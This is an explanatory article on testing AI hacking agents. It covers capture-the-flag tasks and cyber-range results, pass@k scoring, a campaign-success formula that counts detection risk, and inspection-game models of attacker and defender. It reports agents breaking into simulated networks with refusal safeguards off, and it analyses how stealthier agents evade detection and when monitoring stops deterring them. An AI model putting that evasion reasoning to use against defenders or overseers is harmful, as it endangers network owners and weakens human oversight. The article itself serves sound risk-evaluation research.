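# Including detection risk in tests of AI hacking agents, using inspection games

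## How AI hacking agents are tested and what defenders see

An AI hacking agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer to break into other computers. Governments, AI companies and independent laboratories test such agents to learn how much harm they could do if misused. Most of these tests count successes and ignore failures, so an agent that breaks in on its seventh try is still recorded as successful. On a real network, a failed try can alert the people who guard it, and they may shut the intruder out before it can try again. A test that leaves out this risk will tend to overstate what an agent can do against a monitored network, and it is hard to guess by how much without measuring it.

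Tests of AI hacking agents come from computer security, as does what people know about how defenders notice attacks. The inspection game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In this model, an inspector with limited resources decides when to check, and another party decides whether and when to break a rule. The model fits hacking fairly well, since a defender cannot examine everything and an intruder usually cannot tell what the defender is examining.

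### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

The simpler kind of test comes from competitions among human hackers. In a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, the organiser hides a short string of text (the flag) in a deliberately flawed system, and the contestant must find and exploit the flaw to read the string. The system might be a website that mishandles certain input, with the flag stored in its database. Scoring is easy because the contestant either produces the string or does not.

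In a typical test of an AI agent, the evaluator gives the model a written goal and control of one machine. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The model may scan for other machines, read files, write a small program or abandon an idea that has failed. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget, which evaluators usually set in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Because the same model can take a different path each time, evaluators reset the system and repeat the test. Each run is one attempt.

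The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, has tracked these abilities since 2023. No model could solve its expert-level CTFs before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from the American company Anthropic, succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

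A CTF tests one skill at a time, but an intrusion into a company chains dozens of steps across many machines. To test such intrusions, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attack and defence. AISI says experts build its ranges from machines, services and weaknesses, arranged into a sequence that starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

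AI companies use these scores to decide how tightly to restrict a model. OpenAI puts a model in its top cybersecurity risk class, "Critical", if it meets either of two criteria unaided. The model must either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. "Hardened" refers to how well the target is secured, and neither criterion covers whether anyone is monitoring it. Governments read the scores too. On the day AISI published its latest range results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier models change the risk calculation for all organisations.

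### One suspicious action, from log entry to response

A single action on an ordinary company network shows what a range without defenders leaves out. An intruder controls an employee's laptop and uses it to try a list of likely passwords on an administrator's account at the file server. The server refuses each one and logs the time, the account name, the laptop's address and the result. Nobody reads these entries, because a large organisation produces far more log entries in a day than its staff could read in a year, and nearly all of them record ordinary work.

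Software does the first sorting. The server sends its log to a central store, where a program compares new entries with a set of rules. One rule might look for twenty failed logins from the same address within ten minutes. If the laptop crosses that line, the program raises an alert, an automatic warning that something matches a pattern. Two other common tools raise alerts of their own:

- An intrusion detection system examines network traffic, or activity on a machine, for signs of attack.
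- Endpoint detection and response software runs on each laptop and server (the "endpoints"), records what programs do there, and can block a program or cut the machine off from the network.

The alert then joins a queue in the security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems. An analyst there decides whether the alert matters and how urgent it is, which is called triage. Alerts often have harmless causes, such as a backup program with an expired password, which would produce much the same log entries every night. To distinguish an attack from a harmless fault, the analyst checks who owns the laptop, whether that person is at work, and what else the machine did in the same hour. If the analyst concludes that an attack is under way, the alert becomes a detection.

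Detection only stops an intruder if it leads to a response. The security team disables the account, isolates the laptop and looks for other machines the intruder may have reached. In some organisations, software carries out the first of these steps automatically, which is faster but sometimes locks out an employee who has forgotten a password.

This process can fail at any step. The server's log may never reach the central store, or the rule's threshold may be too high. An analyst with two hundred alerts waiting may close the one caused by the attack. The team may not understand the attack until an hour after the intruder has copied the files. An action that would trigger an alert therefore sets an attacker back much less than one that would end the attack, and an evaluator who wants to penalize an agent for being noisy has to decide whether to penalize it for triggering alerts or only for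 actions that would end the attack.

### Harder ranges, still with nobody watching

When AISI published the Mythos Preview results in April 2026, it acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that there were "no penalties for the model for undertaking actions that would trigger security alerts". AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

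The missing penalty matters more because the agents get further by using more tokens. AISI gave each attempt on the range up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The institute expected it to get further with a larger budget. But a larger budget also allows more actions, and on a monitored network each one is another chance for somebody to notice. Extra tokens that raise the score on an unmonitored range might mostly trigger more alerts on a monitored one, but the April results can't show whether they would.

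Scores still rose quickly. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of the same model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", the institute's range built around industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before.

The following month the American research organisation RAND reported a similar jump on easier tasks. In an earlier study it had given CTFs to novices and to more technical users, who had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. Hardly anyone solved the harder ones, and the measured benefit of AI was too small to distinguish from chance. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using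 prompts that contained no real security knowledge. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person stepped in only to deal with processes that had hung.

Sperisen and colleagues concluded that CTFs may be close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to separate one strong model from another, and that ranges full of passive, vulnerable machines may soon follow. They called for tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and counter it. They said such tests are rare because they are much more complex and expensive to build, and because the result depends on how skilled the defenders are. This dependence makes it hard to compare models, since the same agent could lose to an excellent security team and beat a mediocre one. The RAND researchers also objected that offence-only tests leave out any help AI may be giving defenders.

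AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had left a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy had no planted route because it was meant to test whether a model could discover its own (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

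AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. The table combines the run counts in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) with the times that Constantin gives.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
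|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

This is strong evidence that the models can break into a hardened network, but weaker evidence about a defended one. Thesis9 lists the institute's caveats about the result. Zero Energy had automated security controls that could get in an agent's way, but no security team to review what they detected and remove the intruder. Triage and human response, two steps in the chain above, were therefore missing, so the test doesn't show whether either model could have stayed hidden. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A setup error gave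 the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so although they had no passwords, they began much like an attacker who already has a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search through.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a range shows only that a model can do at least that much. The lack of a security team also doesn't show that one would have caught the agents.

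Two details in the results bear on how heavily a test should penalize failure. A typical success took $168 of computing, which will hardly discourage an attacker from trying again, so if anything limits the number of tries, it will have to be the risk of getting caught. AISI also described the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Experiments often fail, and on a monitored network a failed experiment can leave a log entry just as a wrong password does. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which gives a round-the-clock security team most of a day to notice the attack. An agent can get better at attacking without getting much better at avoiding notice. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, put that model at 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol,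 but at 52% on evasion, up from 51%.

### The game theory needed

When a defender is present, the value of an attack depends on what the defender does, and a sensible defender's choices depend on what attackers are likely to do. Game theory describes this mutual dependence precisely, as a game between players who each choose from a set of actions. Here the players are an attacker and a defender. For every combination of actions, each player receives a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that player.

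Suppose a defender has enough staff to watch only one of two servers on a given night, and an attacker has time to attack only one. The files on server A are worth 1 to the attacker and those on server B are worth 3. An attack on the unwatched server succeeds, and the defender loses what the attacker gains. An attack on the watched server fails, and both get 0.

| | Defender watches A | Defender watches B |
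|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses A | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker chooses B | 3 | 0 |

The numbers are the attacker's payoffs. A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. If the defender always watches B, the attacker's best response is A. But if the attacker always chooses A, the defender should watch A, and then the attacker should switch to B, and the cycle repeats. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of fixed choices in this game is an equilibrium.

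There is an equilibrium if the players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Let the defender watch B with probability *b*, and A the rest of the time. An attack on A succeeds when the defender is watching B, so it is worth *b* × 1 on average. An attack on B is worth (1 − *b*) × 3. If one of these were larger, the attacker would always choose that server and the defender would regret not watching it more. The two must therefore be equal:

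*b* = 3(1 − *b*), which gives *b* = 3/4.

The same reasoning from the defender's side gives the attacker's plan. If the attacker chooses A with probability *a*, the defender loses *a* on average when watching B and 3(1 − *a*) when watching A. Setting these losses equal gives *a* = 3/4 as well. The attacker therefore mostly targets A, the less valuable server, while the defender mostly guards B. The attacker gains 3/4 a night on average, much less than the 3 that B would yield if unguarded.

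This calculation assumes that both players know the payoffs and that the attacker can learn the defender's odds but not which server is being watched tonight. Real security teams rarely choose their shifts by solving equations, and a language model may not weigh its risks this way. The equilibrium is still a useful reference point because a defender who departs from it becomes easier to exploit. If *b* were 1/2, for example, an attacker who always targeted B would gain 1.5 a night, twice as much as before.

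A range with no defenders is an extreme case of the same thing. It amounts to a game in which the defender watches nothing, whatever the agent does, so an agent that cares only about reaching its goal does best by trying everything it can think of.

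## What pass@k assumes, and what changes when detection ends a campaign

Evaluators usually score repeated attempts with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and no attempt affects another, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. That figure assumes the attacker loses nothing by failing. On a monitored network, the same agent may be detected and stopped before it makes ten attempts, so an agent that is harder to detect can be more dangerous even if it has a lower chance of success per attempt.

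### From programming tests to hacking tests

Pass@k comes from research on programs that write programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems, each with automatic checks called unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it wrote one program for each, and 70.2% when it wrote 100 for each and only one had to pass.

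Earlier researchers had generated exactly *k* programs per problem, which makes the score vary a lot by luck. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number *n* (200 in their case), counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. It may seem simpler to put the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, into the first formula, but Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased estimate, which on average comes out too low.

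In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The estimator puts its pass@5 at 1 − 56/252 = 0.78, while the observed rate gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Ten attempts are too few for either number to be very reliable. With three successes, as Mythos Preview had, the estimate would have been 0.92. An agent with no successes in testing gets an estimate of 0 for every *k*, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this doesn't make its true chance zero. An agent with *p* = 0.10 fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

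Hacking tests also use pass@k, with widely different values of *k*. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists 3 attempts for the CTF benchmark Cybench, 12 for OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent that solves a task with probability *p* = 0.15 on each attempt would score 39% with 3 attempts and 99% with 30.

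OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports pass@4 for a set of reverse-engineering tasks, which require the agent to work out what a program does without its source code, and combines five attempts on a set of known browser-engine flaws. An agent's average success rate can be much lower than the share of tasks it solves at least once. On CyScenarioBench, a suite of long attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

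### Four conditions for using it

Pass@k gives an attacker's real chances of success only if attempts are independent, each one starts in a fresh environment, and the attacker loses nothing by checking for success or by failing.

The assumption that attempts are independent holds up well on a single task. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts by language models to solve 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across them rose much more slowly, because a few very hard ones needed many attempts.

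So an evaluator can't put an average *p* into the formula. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks 60% of the time and the other half never. Its average *p* is 0.30, but its pass@10 is 0.50, not 0.97. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested GPT-5.5 on attacks that begin from a foothold inside a simulated company network. The model solved 31.7% of the tasks on average over three attempts, and 43.9% at least once. If every task had been equally hard, three independent attempts would have solved about 68%.

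Attempts also stop being independent once an agent learns from its failures. Wei and colleagues had a model read the record of its last failed attempt and revise its own instructions before trying again. This worked better than repeating the attempt unchanged, and they note that the usual pass@k estimator no longer applies. Dependence between attempts can therefore help the attacker, and pass@k from independent runs may then underestimate its chance of success.

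Evaluators try to start each run in a fresh environment. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) reset the target and restore the attacking machine to a clean copy after every run, which removes its command history, temporary files and any credentials the agent generated. On a real network, by contrast, a locked account stays locked, and an engineer may investigate a service that the agent crashed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the pass@k estimator is valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones.

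Results from software repair suggest how much the effects of earlier work can matter. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) cites ChainSWE, a test in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt started from a correct copy of the program, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work. Those agents had no opponent, so the numbers don't carry over to hacking, where a defender may make later attempts harder and a stolen password may make them easier.

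Pass@k assumes that attempts can be checked without penalty, which is reasonable for programs with unit tests. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an agent whose best attempt is picked by an oracle that knows the tests in advance. An improved Codex solved 77.5% of problems when the tests were used to choose among 100 programs, but 44.5% when the program with the highest probability under the model was chosen instead. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) likewise found that without a perfect check, success levelled off at around 100 samples, even though further samples included correct answers to more problems.

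Wei and colleagues argue that hackers can do this check with almost no effort, since an intruder who has gained access usually knows it. That is mostly right, but on a live network the check itself can risk detection. The obvious way to test a stolen password is to log in with it, and the server records the login.

Evaluators' own checks can be wrong too. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts at CTF tasks and found evidence of a real exploit behind only 62–87% of the captured flags, depending on the benchmark. Some of the others came from files that exposed the flag or from solutions the model remembered. Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17.4–22.6% and changed the ranking. An inflated *p* inflates both pass@k and any measure of a whole campaign.

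Evaluations mostly measure the cost of failure by the money spent on computing. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt at $3, *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) set a limit of $0.75 per challenge, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) adds the price of paid tools to that of tokens. Under all of these schemes, a failed attempt that is likely to be detected costs the same as one that is likely to go unnoticed.

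The closest precedent for a real penalty again comes from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write up to 200 programs per problem and stop at the first one that passed some basic tests. A correct program earned 1 point, while a program that passed the basic tests but failed more thorough ones lost between 0 and 8 points. Even with free computing, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model facing a heavy penalty it could be zero, meaning the model was better left unused. The penalty applied only to wrong programs that the basic tests missed. An intruder is in nearly the opposite position, since the failures that do it the most harm are the ones a defender catches.

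Pass@k also affects how evaluators set up an agent. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that the best randomness setting was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because only one of the 100 had to work. An agent set up for 100 attempts therefore succeeds less often on each, and on a monitored network it would give the defender more failures to notice.

Some evaluators also report pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats as a measure of consistency. A single failed attempt rules out success by this standard, but pass^k still depends only on *p*, like pass@k. The two measures therefore always rank two agents in the same order on a given target, regardless of how often a defender would notice either one.

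### The chance that a whole campaign succeeds

To include the defender, let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt leads to a detection and a response that ends the campaign. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds, with probability *s* = *p*.
- It fails and the defender ends the campaign, with probability *b* = (1 − *p*)*d*.
- It fails and the campaign continues, with probability 1 − *s* − *b*.

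The agent reaches attempt number *j* only if all the earlier ones failed without ending the campaign. The probability that it first succeeds on attempt *j* is therefore *s*(1 − *s* − *b*)ʲ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities for attempts 1 to *k* gives a geometric series, and its sum is

campaign success = *s*/(*s* + *b*) × [1 − (1 − *s* − *b*)ᵏ].

The fraction is the chance that a campaign ends in success rather than detection if it runs until one of them happens. The bracket is the chance that success or detection happens within *k* attempts. The derivation is simple, but the result is not an established metric.

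With *d* = 0 the formula reduces to pass@k, and with *d* = 1 it gives *p*, the chance of succeeding on the agent's only attempt. Wei and colleagues drew a similar distinction between environments. They call an environment *non-stateful* if the attacker can return it to its starting condition or has many identical copies. An example is cracking scrambled passwords from a stolen file, since the attacker has the file on their own machine. In a *stateful* environment, the effects of earlier attempts persist, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords. They set *k* to 1 for stateful environments.

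Wei and colleagues tested the openly available model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on 36 CTF tasks from a competition for high-school students, where a single attempt succeeded 58% of the time. They then gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100, a processor for AI work, at a cost of under $36. In the non-stateful setting, the attacker could use that budget for up to 33 attempts of ordinary length, which could raise success by more than 40% over the single-attempt score. An attacker with only one attempt has to use the budget beforehand, for instance to train the model on its own past successes. Wei and colleagues concluded that evaluators should assess the two settings separately.

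However, the stateful half of that comparison used the same resettable tasks, with no defender or locked accounts. The researchers counted only one attempt at each task, which amounts to assuming *d* = 1. Most networks will have a *d* between 0 and 1, because their defenders catch some failures and miss others.

Suppose two hypothetical models attack the same target. Model A is strong and noisy, with *p* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.50, so *s* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. Model B is weaker and quieter, with *p* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.05, so *s* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425.

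| Attempts allowed | pass@k, A | pass@k, B | Campaign success, A | Campaign success, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

A has a higher pass@10 than B, at 0.97 against 0.80, but B is more likely to succeed in a campaign of up to ten attempts, at 0.69 against 0.46 for A. B overtakes A at the fifth attempt. By then more attempts hardly help A, because only about 4% of its campaigns are still running after the third, while 12% of B's are still running after the tenth.

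With no limit on attempts, the odds of a successful campaign (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal the odds of success on one attempt divided by *d*. Halving *d* helps an attacker as much as doubling the odds on one attempt. A's odds on one attempt are about 2.4 times B's, so A is more likely to succeed in a long campaign unless its failures are more than 2.4 times as likely as B's to end it. In the example they are ten times as likely, so B is more likely to succeed. If the two models had the same *d*, A would be more likely to succeed for any number of attempts, and pass@k would at least rank them correctly.

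Whether real models differ this much in *d* is unknown. Irregular's flat evasion scores only hint that they might, because an evasion score is not an estimate of *d*, and a model that fails less often also gives a defender fewer failures to detect.

The formula also treats *p* and *d* as fixed, although an agent may learn from a failure and a defender may become suspicious after one. It has the agent continue until something stops it, though a careful attacker might give up earlier. The biggest practical difficulty is that a defender can interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. For attempts as long as those on AISI's Zero Energy range, a *p* measured on a range without defenders will probably be too high, so an evaluator has to measure it with a defender present.

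### What a detection can cost the attacker

The formula treats a detection as the end of the campaign, but defenders' responses vary a good deal.

| What the attacker loses | Example of a response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt | Security software stops one program | The attacker starts again, having lost some time and computing |
| The foothold | The security team isolates the compromised laptop | The attacker needs another way in |
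| The target | The team removes the intruder from the whole network and closes the route | The campaign ends |
| A tool or weakness usable everywhere | The team captures a new exploit, and the software's maker fixes the flaw | The campaign ends, and so do others that relied on the flaw |

If detection ends only the current attempt, *d* as defined above is close to zero and pass@k is roughly right, however many alerts the agent sets off.

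Losing a foothold may or may not end a campaign, depending on how easily the attacker can get another. Suppose the attacker regains access with probability *g* after each such loss. Only the remaining detections end the campaign, so *b* becomes (1 − *p*)*d*(1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.5, the probability of success within ten attempts is 0.63 for A and 0.74 for B. With *g* = 0.75 they are level at about 0.77, and with *g* = 0.9 A leads again, by 0.88 to 0.79. An attacker with a large stock of stolen logins might have a *g* close to 0.9. The ranking of two models can thus depend on *g*, which neither model controls, so it would help if evaluators stated what they assume about it.

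The formula leaves out the loss of a tool or weakness, because most of that loss falls outside the campaign. An attacker who knows of a flaw in a popular browser that its maker hasn't discovered could use it against thousands of targets. If one defender captures the exploit and the maker quickly fixes the flaw, the attacker loses most of those opportunities at once. A criminal with one stolen password has much less to lose if detected. To compare the two attackers, an evaluator needs to estimate how large the loss would be as well as how likely it is.

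### Private practice and disposable targets

A good reason to leave pass@k unchanged is that attackers can make many of their failed attempts where no defender can see them. Software is the clearest example. OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code and working copies of a widely used, hardened browser and let it look for flaws without guidance. After 29 hours it had a working exploit, but for a version that lacked some of the released browser's protections. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours.

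Someone who did this on their own computer could fail for all 41 hours without alerting any victim. Pass@k is therefore the right measure for this work, and subtracting points for failed experiments would understate the risk. The same applies to OpenAI's scores for reverse engineering and browser-engine flaws, which count a success if any of several attempts works, because an attacker could do both kinds of work on private copies of the software.

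However, practice helps only as far as the copy resembles the target. The extra 12 hours went into handling differences between two versions of the same browser, and a company's network, with its passwords, local settings and staff habits, is much harder to copy. If an intrusion requires both developing an exploit in private and using it on a monitored network, its overall chance of success is pass@k for the first step multiplied by campaign success for the second. OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk at the "operation and campaign level" and lists repeated attempts among the things it considers.

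Attackers can also treat targets as disposable. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt at each of 1,000 unrelated organisations and doesn't care which attempts succeed. Model A can expect about 300 successes and model B about 150. A is also detected about 350 times, compared with 43 for B, but each detection only closes off a target that the attacker was about to leave anyway. In the hands of a criminal looking for any victim who will pay, A is the more dangerous model, and ranking the two by campaign success against one target would put them in the wrong order.

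This depends on the targets being unrelated. Organisations often buy protection from the same security company, which can block an attacker's tools for every customer after seeing them at one. They also run the same software, so a fix prompted by one intrusion protects the others. In the extreme case, the attacker goes through the targets one by one and the first detection protects all the rest. The expected number of successes is then about *s*/*b*, or 0.9 for A and 3.5 for B.

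Real warnings are slower and less complete than that, but they don't have to be very good to matter. If one detection in a hundred leads to a warning that protects every remaining target, A can expect about 83 successes out of the 1,000 and B about 122. If only one detection in a thousand does, A is ahead again, with about 253 to B's 147. The attacker's speed also matters, because one who strikes all 1,000 organisations within the same hour will have most of the 300 successes before any warning arrives.

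## Modelling the attacker and the defender as an inspection game

The formula for campaign success assumes that the attacker has already decided to attack and that the defender's alertness never changes. In practice, an attacker can leave a well-guarded company alone, and a security team can look harder when it expects trouble. An inspection game includes both choices. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious work on these games to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. Researchers have since applied inspection games to tax audits, pollution control and fare dodging.

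In all of these cases, the party under inspection can plan around the inspector. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) excludes ordinary quality control from the subject because a faulty part on a production line doesn't try to get past the inspector.

### One attack and one inspection

The smallest version has one decision on each side. An intruder has a stolen password for one account on a company's network, and decides whether to attack tonight or refrain. An analyst decides whether to inspect what the account does tonight. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The result depends on six numbers:

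- *G* is the attacker's gain from an attack that nobody stops.
- *L* is the attacker's loss from getting caught.
- *d* is the chance that an inspection catches the attack in time.
- *c* is the defender's cost of inspecting, whether or not there is an attack.
- *D* is the damage from an attack that nobody stops.
- *R* is the part of that damage the defender saves by catching the attack.

In the campaign formula, *d* was the chance that a failed attempt ended the campaign. Here it applies to any attack that the defender inspects. If the defender inspects with probability *q*, the attacker gets caught with probability *qd*.

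An attacker under inspection gains *G* with probability 1 − *d* and loses *L* with probability *d*, so its average payoff is *G* − *d*(*G* + *L*). The defender pays *c* and saves *dR* on average. Let *d* = 0.8 and, in any unit of money, *G* = 100, *L* = 50, *c* = 1, *R* = 50 and *D* = 100. The payoffs are then as follows, with the attacker's first.

| | Defender inspects | Defender does not inspect |
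|---|---|---|
| Attacker attacks | −20, −61 | 100, −100 |
| Attacker refrains | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender never inspects, the attacker should attack. The defender should then inspect, because spending 1 saves 40 on average. If inspection is certain, an attack loses the attacker 20 on average, so the attacker should refrain. Inspections then find nothing, so the defender should stop inspecting, which returns both players to where they began.

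The cycle occurs only if inspecting an attack saves more than it costs (*dR* > *c*) and attacking loses money on average when inspection is certain (*d*(*G* + *L*) > *G*). *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) uses the same conditions in a slightly different game, in which the inspector keeps the criminal's fine and loses whatever an uncaught criminal gains, so *R* equals *G* + *L*. That assumption suits a tax office better than a company, which seldom recovers anything from a hacker, so *R* is a separate number here.

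### Deriving the two probabilities

As in the game with two servers, each player has to randomise in a way that leaves the other with no reason to prefer either choice. Refraining is worth 0 to the attacker, and attacking is worth *G* − *qd*(*G* + *L*). Setting these equal gives the defender's inspection rate:

*q*\* = *G* / (*d*(*G* + *L*)) = 100 / (0.8 × 150) = 0.83.

Suppose the attacker attacks with probability *a*. An inspection then saves *adR* on average and costs *c*, and setting these equal gives

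*a*\* = *c* / (*dR*) = 1 / (0.8 × 50) = 0.025.

The analyst inspects the account on about five nights in six, and the attacker attacks on one night in forty. The attacker gains nothing on average, and the defender loses *a*\**D*, or 2.5 a night. The defender would lose the same amount by never inspecting if attacks stayed this rare, but attacks would become more common without inspections, so the defender has to keep inspecting.

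Each player's rate depends only on the other player's payoffs. The inspection rate depends on the attacker's gain and loss, and the attack rate depends on the defender's costs and savings. Doubling the attacker's loss *L* to 100 lowers the inspection rate from 0.83 to 0.63 but leaves the attack rate at 0.025. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the attack rate and doesn't change the inspection rate.

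Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, treat this as the model's main puzzle, because it implies that harsher penalties don't reduce crime. This happens because the defender reacts to any drop in attacks. If a harsher penalty led attackers to attack on only one night in a hundred, an inspection would save 0.4 on average but cost 1, so the defender would inspect less until attacking was worthwhile again. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, Tsebelis, the first scholar to apply inspection games to criminal justice, drew the same conclusion about penalties.

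### The point at which inspection stops deterring

If attackers become harder to detect, the defender has to inspect more often to keep attacks unprofitable. But the defender can't inspect more than all the time. *q*\* reaches 1 when

*d* = *G* / (*G* + *L*),

which is two thirds in the example. Below this value an attack pays even under constant inspection, so the attacker always attacks. The defender still inspects every time, because each inspection saves more than it costs, but now only to limit the damage.

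| Detection chance *d* | Inspection rate | Attack rate | Attacker's average gain | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.021 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.025 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.029 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 68 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 76 |

When *d* falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the defender's losses barely change, but a further fall to 0.66 multiplies them by more than twenty. The effect of a modest gain in stealth therefore depends on how close the defender already was to the threshold. The jump is abrupt because the example has only one attacker. If there were many attackers with different gains and losses, each would have its own threshold, and attacks would rise more gradually as *d* fell.

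These thresholds could differ widely. An attacker who stands to gain 100 and risks only a stolen login worth 5 has a threshold of 0.95, and few security teams could catch 95% of the attacks they inspect. An attacker who risks exposing an exploit worth 400 for the same gain has a threshold of 0.20. Detection that deters the second attacker may not deter the first. The gain and the loss belong to whoever is running the agent, so the agent's own feelings about getting caught, if it has any, don't affect the threshold.

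Hacking skill enters the game through *G*. Suppose the company's files are worth 200 to the attacker and an unmonitored attack succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5, so that *G* = 100. An agent with *p* = 0.8 has *G* = 160, which raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.76. A defender with *d* = 0.7 could deter the weaker agent but not the stronger one, even though both are equally easy to detect. This example adds *p* to the standard model and assumes that *L* stays the same.

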